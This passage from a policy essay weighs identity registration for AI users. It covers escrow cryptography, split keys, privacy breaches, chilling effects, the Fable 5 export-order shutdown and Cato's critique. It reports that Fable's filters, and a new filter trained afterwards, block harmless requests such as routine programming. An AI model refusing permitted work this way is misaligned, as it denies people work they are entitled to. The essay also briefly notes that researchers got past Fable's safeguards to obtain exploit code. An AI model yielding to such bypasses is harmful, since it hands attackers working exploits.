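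A provider that wanted to identify Owen could therefore try to bypass the opener by comparing his prompts with old accounts. A law could forbid this, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had obeyed it. A technical alternative is to hide the prompts from the provider too. Some chips can run a model in a sealed part of the machine that even the machine's owner can't inspect.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for information that leaves the sealed area. Before sending anything out, the system must record exactly what it is sending, to whom and why, in a log that the user can read and the provider can't secretly alter. In a test with an AI agent, this made tasks 0.44% slower. The log shows users what the provider has seen, but only afterwards, and the system relies on the chip makers. The system would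 also make Owen harder to catch, because the provider would depend on software inside the sealed area to flag his ransom note.

### Who holds the opener's key?

The most obvious danger is that a government could pressure the opener into naming journalists' sources, or that a hacker could steal its key. A stolen key would do less damage than a stolen ordinary register, because the key is useless without the providers' encrypted numbers and the issuer's list of names. But a government that could force the opener to cooperate could probably force the providers and the issuer to do so too.

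Camenisch and Lysyanskaya suggest dividing the trusted roles among several parties, which is practical because those parties would rarely have to act. In the toy example, two bodies could hold key shares of 8 and 6 instead of one body holding the key, 3. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so 8 + 6 = 14 has the same effect as 3. For Monday's session, the first body calculates 16⁸ = 12 and the second calculates 16⁶ = 4, both modulo 23. They can multiply these results without showing each other their shares. The product is 48, which equals 2 modulo 23, the number needed to uncover Owen's 9.

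More elaborate methods let any three of five bodies together reveal a user's name. To illustrate the effect of splitting the key, using invented figures, suppose each body has a 5% chance of being hacked or corrupted in a given year and a 10% chance of failing to answer a valid court order in time, independently of the others.

| Who must take part | Chance that wrongdoers can open names | Chance that a valid order fails |
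|---|---|---|
| A single body | 5% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| All five | About 1 in 3 million | 41% |

Requiring three of five is better than a single opener on both counts, while requiring all five would block many legitimate investigations. But the calculation depends on the bodies being independent. If all five use the same software, one flaw could expose them all, and if they are all in one country, one government could order them to cooperate. A court, a data protection authority, a university and two organisations abroad would be a safer mix, although the foreign bodies might be slower. At least three of the five would need staff on call for emergencies, such as somebody threatening to kill people that night.

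Splitting the key doesn't stop the key-holders from quietly agreeing to open too many names. Kohlweiss and Miers (2015), in *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, propose a system in which users can check afterwards whether someone has wiretapped them. The police would object to suspects finding out during an investigation. Delaying the check by several months would mostly meet that objection, and the check would still expose key-holders who had been decrypting thousands of names without good reason.

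Splitting also doesn't help if somebody breaks the encryption. The 2001 scheme relies on a mathematical problem that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Anyone who had saved the encrypted numbers could then open them without asking the five bodies. An escrow system built today should use newer encryption, and providers should delete the encrypted numbers when they delete the logs.

### Lenders and issuers

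Owen could avoid all of this by borrowing a credential. The opener would then reveal the lender, as a gun trace reveals a straw purchaser. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya try to discourage lending with a system that publishes an encrypted copy of each user's other secrets, which the secret number on the user's phone unlocks. A user who gives a friend that number lets the friend use every credential the user has. The system can also include a secret from outside the system, such as the one that controls the user's bank account.

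This would deter most people who have a bank account worth protecting, but it would do less to deter someone who signs up only to earn a dollar and has nothing else in the system. A lender could also keep the phone and approve each of the stranger's logins, without handing over any secret. Adler and colleagues expect businesses to do this on a large scale if services don't limit how often people can use a credential. They recommend that credentials expire or that holders regularly prove their identity again, which would make lending less convenient but wouldn't stop a willing accomplice.

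Users have to trust the issuer to check passports properly, but they don't have to trust it not to track them, because the mathematics prevents it from recognising its credentials when people use them. If a careless or corrupt issuer gives Owen a credential in his neighbour's name, the opener will decrypt the number correctly, the issuer will find the neighbour's name beside it, and the police will go to the neighbour's house. The neighbour might find the accusation especially hard to disprove, because the court would have been told that the cryptography couldn't be wrong.

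## What does registration cost in privacy and access?

Registration reduces privacy because it links people's names to what they asked an AI system. It also shuts out people who can't or won't prove who they are. Both harms grow with the number of people on the register, so checks limited to the most dangerous capabilities would do much less harm than a register of everybody, but they would also miss most ordinary fraud.

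AI companies don't appear to have measured how much registration reduces users' privacy or access. The best evidence comes from age checks, Wikipedia traffic, a copyright lawsuit and a government order that shut down two AI models in June 2026.

### Two files about one person

Besides the usage log, a registered user leaves behind an identity file, which holds a name and perhaps a passport picture and a selfie.

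Suppose Helen, a nurse in Bristol, verifies her account and then asks a chatbot about a lump in her breast, a mistake she made at work and how to leave her husband. The identity file shows only that she has an account, and the log shows the worries but not whose they are. Anyone with both files would know that the worries are Helen's, and could tell her husband or blackmail her.

The two files together can also reveal things she never typed. Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that AI makes it easy to infer sensitive facts by combining ordinary data. If Helen asks about folic acid one week and maternity pay the next, software could guess that she is pregnant, and the identity file would connect that guess to her.

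In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes on privacy, ran the survey itself, questioning 1,944 American adults online, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026). The exact percentage may be off, but chatbot conversations contain personal secrets of a kind that bank records and gun registers hardly ever hold.

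Mondaq's *Defending Human Agency In The Age Of Agentic AI* (2026) compares prompts to conversations with ourselves and argues that companies should make it technically impossible to connect prompts to a name. Anthropic's arrangement protects privacy less than that. Its contractor Persona holds the identity documents, so a thief would have to break into both companies to get the documents and the prompts, but a court could order each company to hand over what it holds.

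### Stolen documents and exposed code

In 2025, hackers broke into the systems of 5CA, a customer service contractor for the messaging platform Discord, and tried to extort a ransom. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the hackers may have seen the ID photographs of about 70,000 users, and may also have taken names, email addresses and messages to support staff. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photographs, SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports. Even 70,000 is a large number for a contractor that mainly handled customer service, though South Korea's 2011 breach affected 500 times as many people.

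5CA had the photographs because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. A company can delete a passport picture within seconds if software accepts it, but if the user disputes the result, the company has to keep the picture until a person has reviewed it. The users who had the most trouble with the check therefore faced the greatest privacy risk. An AI company that checked all its users would face many more appeals.

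In February 2026, three security researchers found a readable copy of Persona's front-end code, the part that runs in a user's browser, on a test server. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the code described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that linked a person to terrorism or espionage. Discord had already stopped using Persona after a trial of less than a month.

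Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the 269 checks were options and that clients would not necessarily need them all. Its director of security wrote in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) that the server had never held customer data and that browsers already downloaded the same code in a less readable form. He admitted that the company's security policy had been unclear. Persona also told Malwarebytes that it worked with no federal agency (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). However, Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn’t secure* reports that the company was pursuing contracts to secure government employees' accounts.

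The incident exposed no identity documents, and some of the alarm was excessive. A better reason for concern is that a user who submits a passport can't see which checks the AI company has ordered. She may think she is only proving that she is a real person, when software is also searching the news for mentions of her. In a case study quoted in the researchers' post, which Nexa Center republished, Persona says that OpenAI "screens millions monthly", over 99% of them automatically. AI companies could address much of this concern by publishing the list of checks they buy.

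### Kept for a lawsuit

OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. But in 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered the company to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted in TechRound, 2025), because The New York Times was suing it for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written.

The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users, including paying ones, and most API customers. It excluded ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers, and businesses with zero data retention had no stored chats to preserve. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. But OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the company would keep storing some chats from April to September because the newspaper was still demanding them. These would not include any chats from Britain, Switzerland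 or the European Economic Area.

In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million of the tens of billions of chats it had kept, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and supply only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. According to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the judge called users' privacy interests "sincere" but thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the court's confidentiality rules protected them well enough. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. Two months later, another judge in the case ordered the company to produce a further 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

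None of this had anything to do with tracing criminals. If a government made providers keep logs for a year to catch fraudsters, anyone else who persuaded a court to order their release could get them too. Removing names helps, but a chat about a mistake on a particular hospital ward may still identify Helen. A provider can rule out such disclosure only by not having the logs, which also makes tracing impossible.

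### Do people ask less when someone is recording?

In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney tested whether the revelations discouraged people from reading Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects, which is legal. He chose articles using the US Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism-related keywords and compared their traffic before and after the revelations, over a total of 32 months.

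Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to pages about terrorism fell by nearly 30%. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that average monthly views fell by 526,614. Interest in terrorism might have declined anyway, but traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially private, as we'd expect if readers were afraid of being watched.

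An experiment can separate fear from other causes. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed about 5,000 people in Kazakhstan and reminded a random group that the government monitors the internet. The reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. Assuring people of their privacy made no difference. Three points is far less than 30%, but the survey measured the effect of a single reminder on people who probably already knew about the monitoring.

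Neither study involved chatbots, whose users often seem to forget that someone might read what they type. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes an experiment with just eight participants, who showed no sign of thinking about privacy while using an ordinary chatbot. When researchers added a panel that pointed out sensitive details, the participants disguised those details but made little effort to protect others the panel missed. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that seven people who tried such a panel became more cautious about what they told chatbots.

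This suggests that people censor themselves when something reminds them of the record, and being asked for a passport is a strong reminder. Registration is supposed to deter criminals in the same way, so a provider that expects it to deter fraudsters should expect it to inhibit journalists too. The provider could at least limit the reminder to risky uses by asking for identification when someone requests a restricted capability, but not when they ask a medical question, such as what a lump might be.

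The randomised trial of identity checks suggested earlier could also measure the chilling effect, if the company compared how often each group asked about illness, politics or computer security. The company would need to use only each group's total for each topic, because tracking what individuals asked would give them another reason not to ask.

### Who fails the check?

When Anthropic introduced its ID check, it refused scans, temporary paper documents and IDs stored on a phone, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude*. Someone waiting for a replacement driving licence, or a European with only the EU's new digital wallet to hand, could therefore fail.

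Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to publish how many people lack an accepted document or how often a check rejects a genuine one. Anthropic has said it had deployed one model, Claude Fable 5, to "hundreds of millions of people", which gives a sense of the possible scale. Suppose that means 300 million, that 1% of them have no accepted document, and that the check wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. Both percentages are invented.

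300 million × 0.01 + 297 million × 0.01 ≈ 6 million people.

About half of these would have valid documents and good reason to appeal. If they all did, human reviewers would have to look at around 3 million sets of documents, more than 40 times as many as hackers may have seen in Discord's case. The company could reduce the number of appeals by making its software more lenient, but then more impostors would pass.

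The real number today must be far smaller, because Anthropic checks only a few users. But someone whose legitimate security research looks like hacking is more likely to be checked.

A valid passport doesn't help people in countries where a company won't sell access. Some use unofficial resellers, like those used for the 187 academic papers described earlier. A scientist who buys access this way may not know which model produced her results.

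Registration can also put small firms at a disadvantage, because compliance forms take about as long to fill in for a company of five as for a company of five thousand. Similarly, small American banks generally pay more for compliance, relative to their size, than large ones do.

### The order that switched off two models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and only vetted partners could use it. Amazon's researchers then got past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

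After the US government learned of this, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order allowed to use them. Its other models stayed available.

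Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that the government had withdrawn a widely used product over a narrow weakness and that publicly available models could find the same flaws. It later tested eight less capable models on the one exploit, and all eight reproduced it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others could check it because most of the models were on sale.

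Lawyers doubted that the government had the power to do this. For years, the Commerce Department had advised that using software on somebody else's computer was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department control such use. Legion, a small company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It is based in the United States but employs developers in Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

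The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, it let certain trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. On 30 June, it withdrew the order, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic's account of the settlement doesn't mention any new identity check.

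### Would a register have helped?

Americans might have kept their access if Anthropic had known every user's nationality, but the registers that people propose for tracing misuse wouldn't have shown it. Privacy Pointers' *The Fable 5 Shutdown* observes that a provider can block a whole country but can't tell whether a programmer in Texas is a citizen or is there on a visa. Checking driving licences wouldn't solve this, since most states' licences don't show citizenship, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

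To obey the order precisely, Anthropic would have needed the immigration status of every user, including every customer's employees. Checking passports could wrongly exclude people. American export rules normally treat permanent residents and refugees like citizens, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so a refugee with a foreign passport may be entitled to access. When a company buys access for its staff, the AI provider may know nothing about the individuals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised firms to consider working out which of their users were foreign nationals.

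Many people would rather AI companies never had information about their citizenship. Dean Ball, a former White House official, warned Americans to expect "to have to prove your citizenship to use Anthropic models" (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026)). Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* describes a scenario in which international law firms have to decide which lawyers can use which tools by citizenship rather than job. Some users suspected that Anthropic's ID checks were meant to establish citizenship. The company denied this, and had published the relevant policy on 8 June, four days before the US order limiting foreign access.

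A nationality field would make such orders easier to carry out, and probably more tempting to issue. The June order inconvenienced American customers as well as foreigners, so the government heard from both. An order that removed access only from, say, Indian programmers would have met less resistance at home. There is no way to know whether the wider disruption shortened the ban.

Companies may also exclude more people than the law requires, to be safe. In 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of refusing to consider refugees and people granted asylum for jobs, and of wrongly citing export rules as the reason. An AI company that was unsure about somebody's papers would have a similar incentive to refuse them access.

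A provider doesn't need to know a user's nationality to trace misuse. If the law lets the provider record only that a check took place and who can retrieve the user's name, a later government will find it harder to use the register to exclude people. Providers can keep such a limited record with the credentials described in the previous section, but not with passport scans, which show the holder's nationality.

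### Where do people go instead?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people switched to open-weight or foreign models because an AI company asked for ID. The closest case is Discord, which lost users to competitors such as TeamSpeak and Stoat after it announced age checks in early 2026, according to Biometric Update. The article describes an "exodus" but gives no numbers, and Discord had also had a recent breach, so its users had more than one reason to leave.

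For AI, we mostly have predictions about how users would react. When the court made OpenAI preserve its chats, the programmer Willison thought that paying API customers might well move to providers that could keep their promises to delete data. The Cato Institute expects security researchers and journalists to move to foreign and open-weight tools if they know that a provider is cataloguing their questions. Both predictions are plausible because switching takes a few minutes, and the resistance to Anthropic's 30-day logs showed that big customers care about retention.

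Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why people who want to misuse AI might move too. A weaker model can often match a stronger one if it uses more computing on each answer. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A criminal who left to avoid identity checks might therefore lose some speed and money, but not much capability.

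The June shutdown, when Anthropic's customers couldn't use Fable 5 for 19 days, could provide better evidence. Companies that route requests among many models could check which models those customers switched to and how many customers returned to Fable 5. This would show how easily people switch, but not how many would leave because of a passport check.

### The Cato Institute's eight premises

In November 2026, the Cato Institute set out the most systematic case against know-your-customer rules for AI. It broke the argument for such rules into eight premises and disputed all but the first. To test the premises, it imagined a law that would require AI companies to question and monitor customers who do "cyber-related" work, and keep their logs for at least 30 days.

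| Premise behind KYC rules | Cato's objection | What a supporter could reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies and customers normally decide what records to keep | None | – |
| 2. Some transactions carry a higher risk of crime | Regulators can't separate risky cyber work from routine work and would cover too much | Apply the rule to named models, not to kinds of work |
| 3. Other remedies are missing or inadequate | Nobody has properly tested tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security | Penalties need an identified offender |
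| 4. Reducing the risk requires knowing more about customers | Bank reports are expensive and start few investigations | Check identities without copying the banks' reports |
| 5. Companies can detect risky use precisely | An attacker and a defender may type the same prompt, and the attacker will lie about why | Ask an employer or client to confirm the work |
| 6. Companies won't collect too much or misuse it | Logs would show thieves which firms have which weaknesses, and would discourage questions | Collect less and delete it sooner |
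| 7. Detection leads to enforcement | Many offenders are abroad, and agencies lack money and staff | A provider can close an account without the police |
| 8. Enforcement benefits the public | Agencies may pursue startups, and AI companies may become arms of the state | Limit the duty to a few large providers |

Cato is most persuasive on the sixth premise. A hospital that asks an AI model to look for holes in its network creates a log that lists them, and a register would attach the hospital's name to it. Thousands of such logs would be worth far more to a hacker than Discord's ID photographs. Keeping logs for less time reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and Cato fears that regulators would push the period towards the five years that banks must keep their records.

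Cato's objection to the fifth premise is weaker and partly supports registration. Cato describes a tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang who enter the same prompt, and says that nobody could tell them apart without more information about them. That is why a provider might want to know who they are. Cato answers that honest firms would tell the truth while criminals pretended to, so the rule would select for candour. This is true of a form that people fill in themselves, but less true if the provider checks the answers by phoning the hospital.

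The third objection also depends on the information it opposes collecting. Longer prison sentences deter only people who expect to be caught, so they would do little about anonymous users. Better computer security, by contrast, works against attackers nobody can identify, and would be worth funding whether or not anyone builds a register.

Cato makes an exception for partners with early access to the most capable systems because it thinks checking them is less restrictive than the alternatives.

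The June order offers some support for this exception. The government restored Mythos to vetted organisations five days before the public got Fable back, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. It could do so because Anthropic knew who those organisations were. Fable's filters treat every user as a possible attacker and are designed to block some requests that are probably harmless. Supporters of narrow checks can reasonably say that vetting gives a security researcher more freedom than anonymity does.

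The first organisations to regain access to Mythos were ones that run or protect critical infrastructure. An independent researcher would have had to wait, and would then have received the version with stricter filters. A vetting scheme needs a way to admit independent researchers, or the useful capabilities will stay with large institutions.

### Everyone, or only the riskiest users?

The table compares a universal register with checks required only for the most dangerous capabilities. It again assumes a provider with 300 million users. The 50,000 vetted users, the error rate and the times are invented.

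| | Everyone | Users of the most dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 300 million | 50,000 |
| Wrongly rejected, if the rate is 1% | 3 million | 500 |
| Users' time | 25 million hours, at five minutes each | 100,000 hours, at two hours each |
| Data held | Names, documents and logs of ordinary conversations | Names, employers, purposes and logs of specialised work |
| Misuse it could reach | Fraud, threats and hacking by people who register truthfully | Only misuse that needs a restricted capability |

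A narrow check can be much more thorough and still impose a far smaller total burden. It also limits the damage from a breach, because hackers who stole every vetted user's file would get fewer IDs than hackers may have seen in the Discord breach. Each file would be more sensitive, though, since it would describe what a laboratory or security firm was working on.

The narrow register would do nothing about the fraudster who wrote to the widower in Leeds, because writing love letters doesn't require a restricted model. A universal register might include him, but it would also record Helen and nearly 300 million other people who have done nothing wrong. Even then, he would appear under his own name only if he had used it to register.

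Anthropic's current practice lies between the two, and can catch some ordinary fraud without checking everybody. It depends heavily on the software that flags users as suspicious, and people who are wrongly flagged have to submit a passport to clear themselves. Anthropic should publish how many users it asks for identification, how many refuse, and how many it later finds did nothing wrong.

Once an open-weight model can do the same dangerous work as a restricted one, narrow checks mostly burden honest scientists. Rules for restricted models should therefore expire unless a regulator confirms, perhaps every six months, that the capability is still hard to get elsewhere. When a rule lapses, the provider should delete the identity files it collected, except those it needs for an ongoing investigation.
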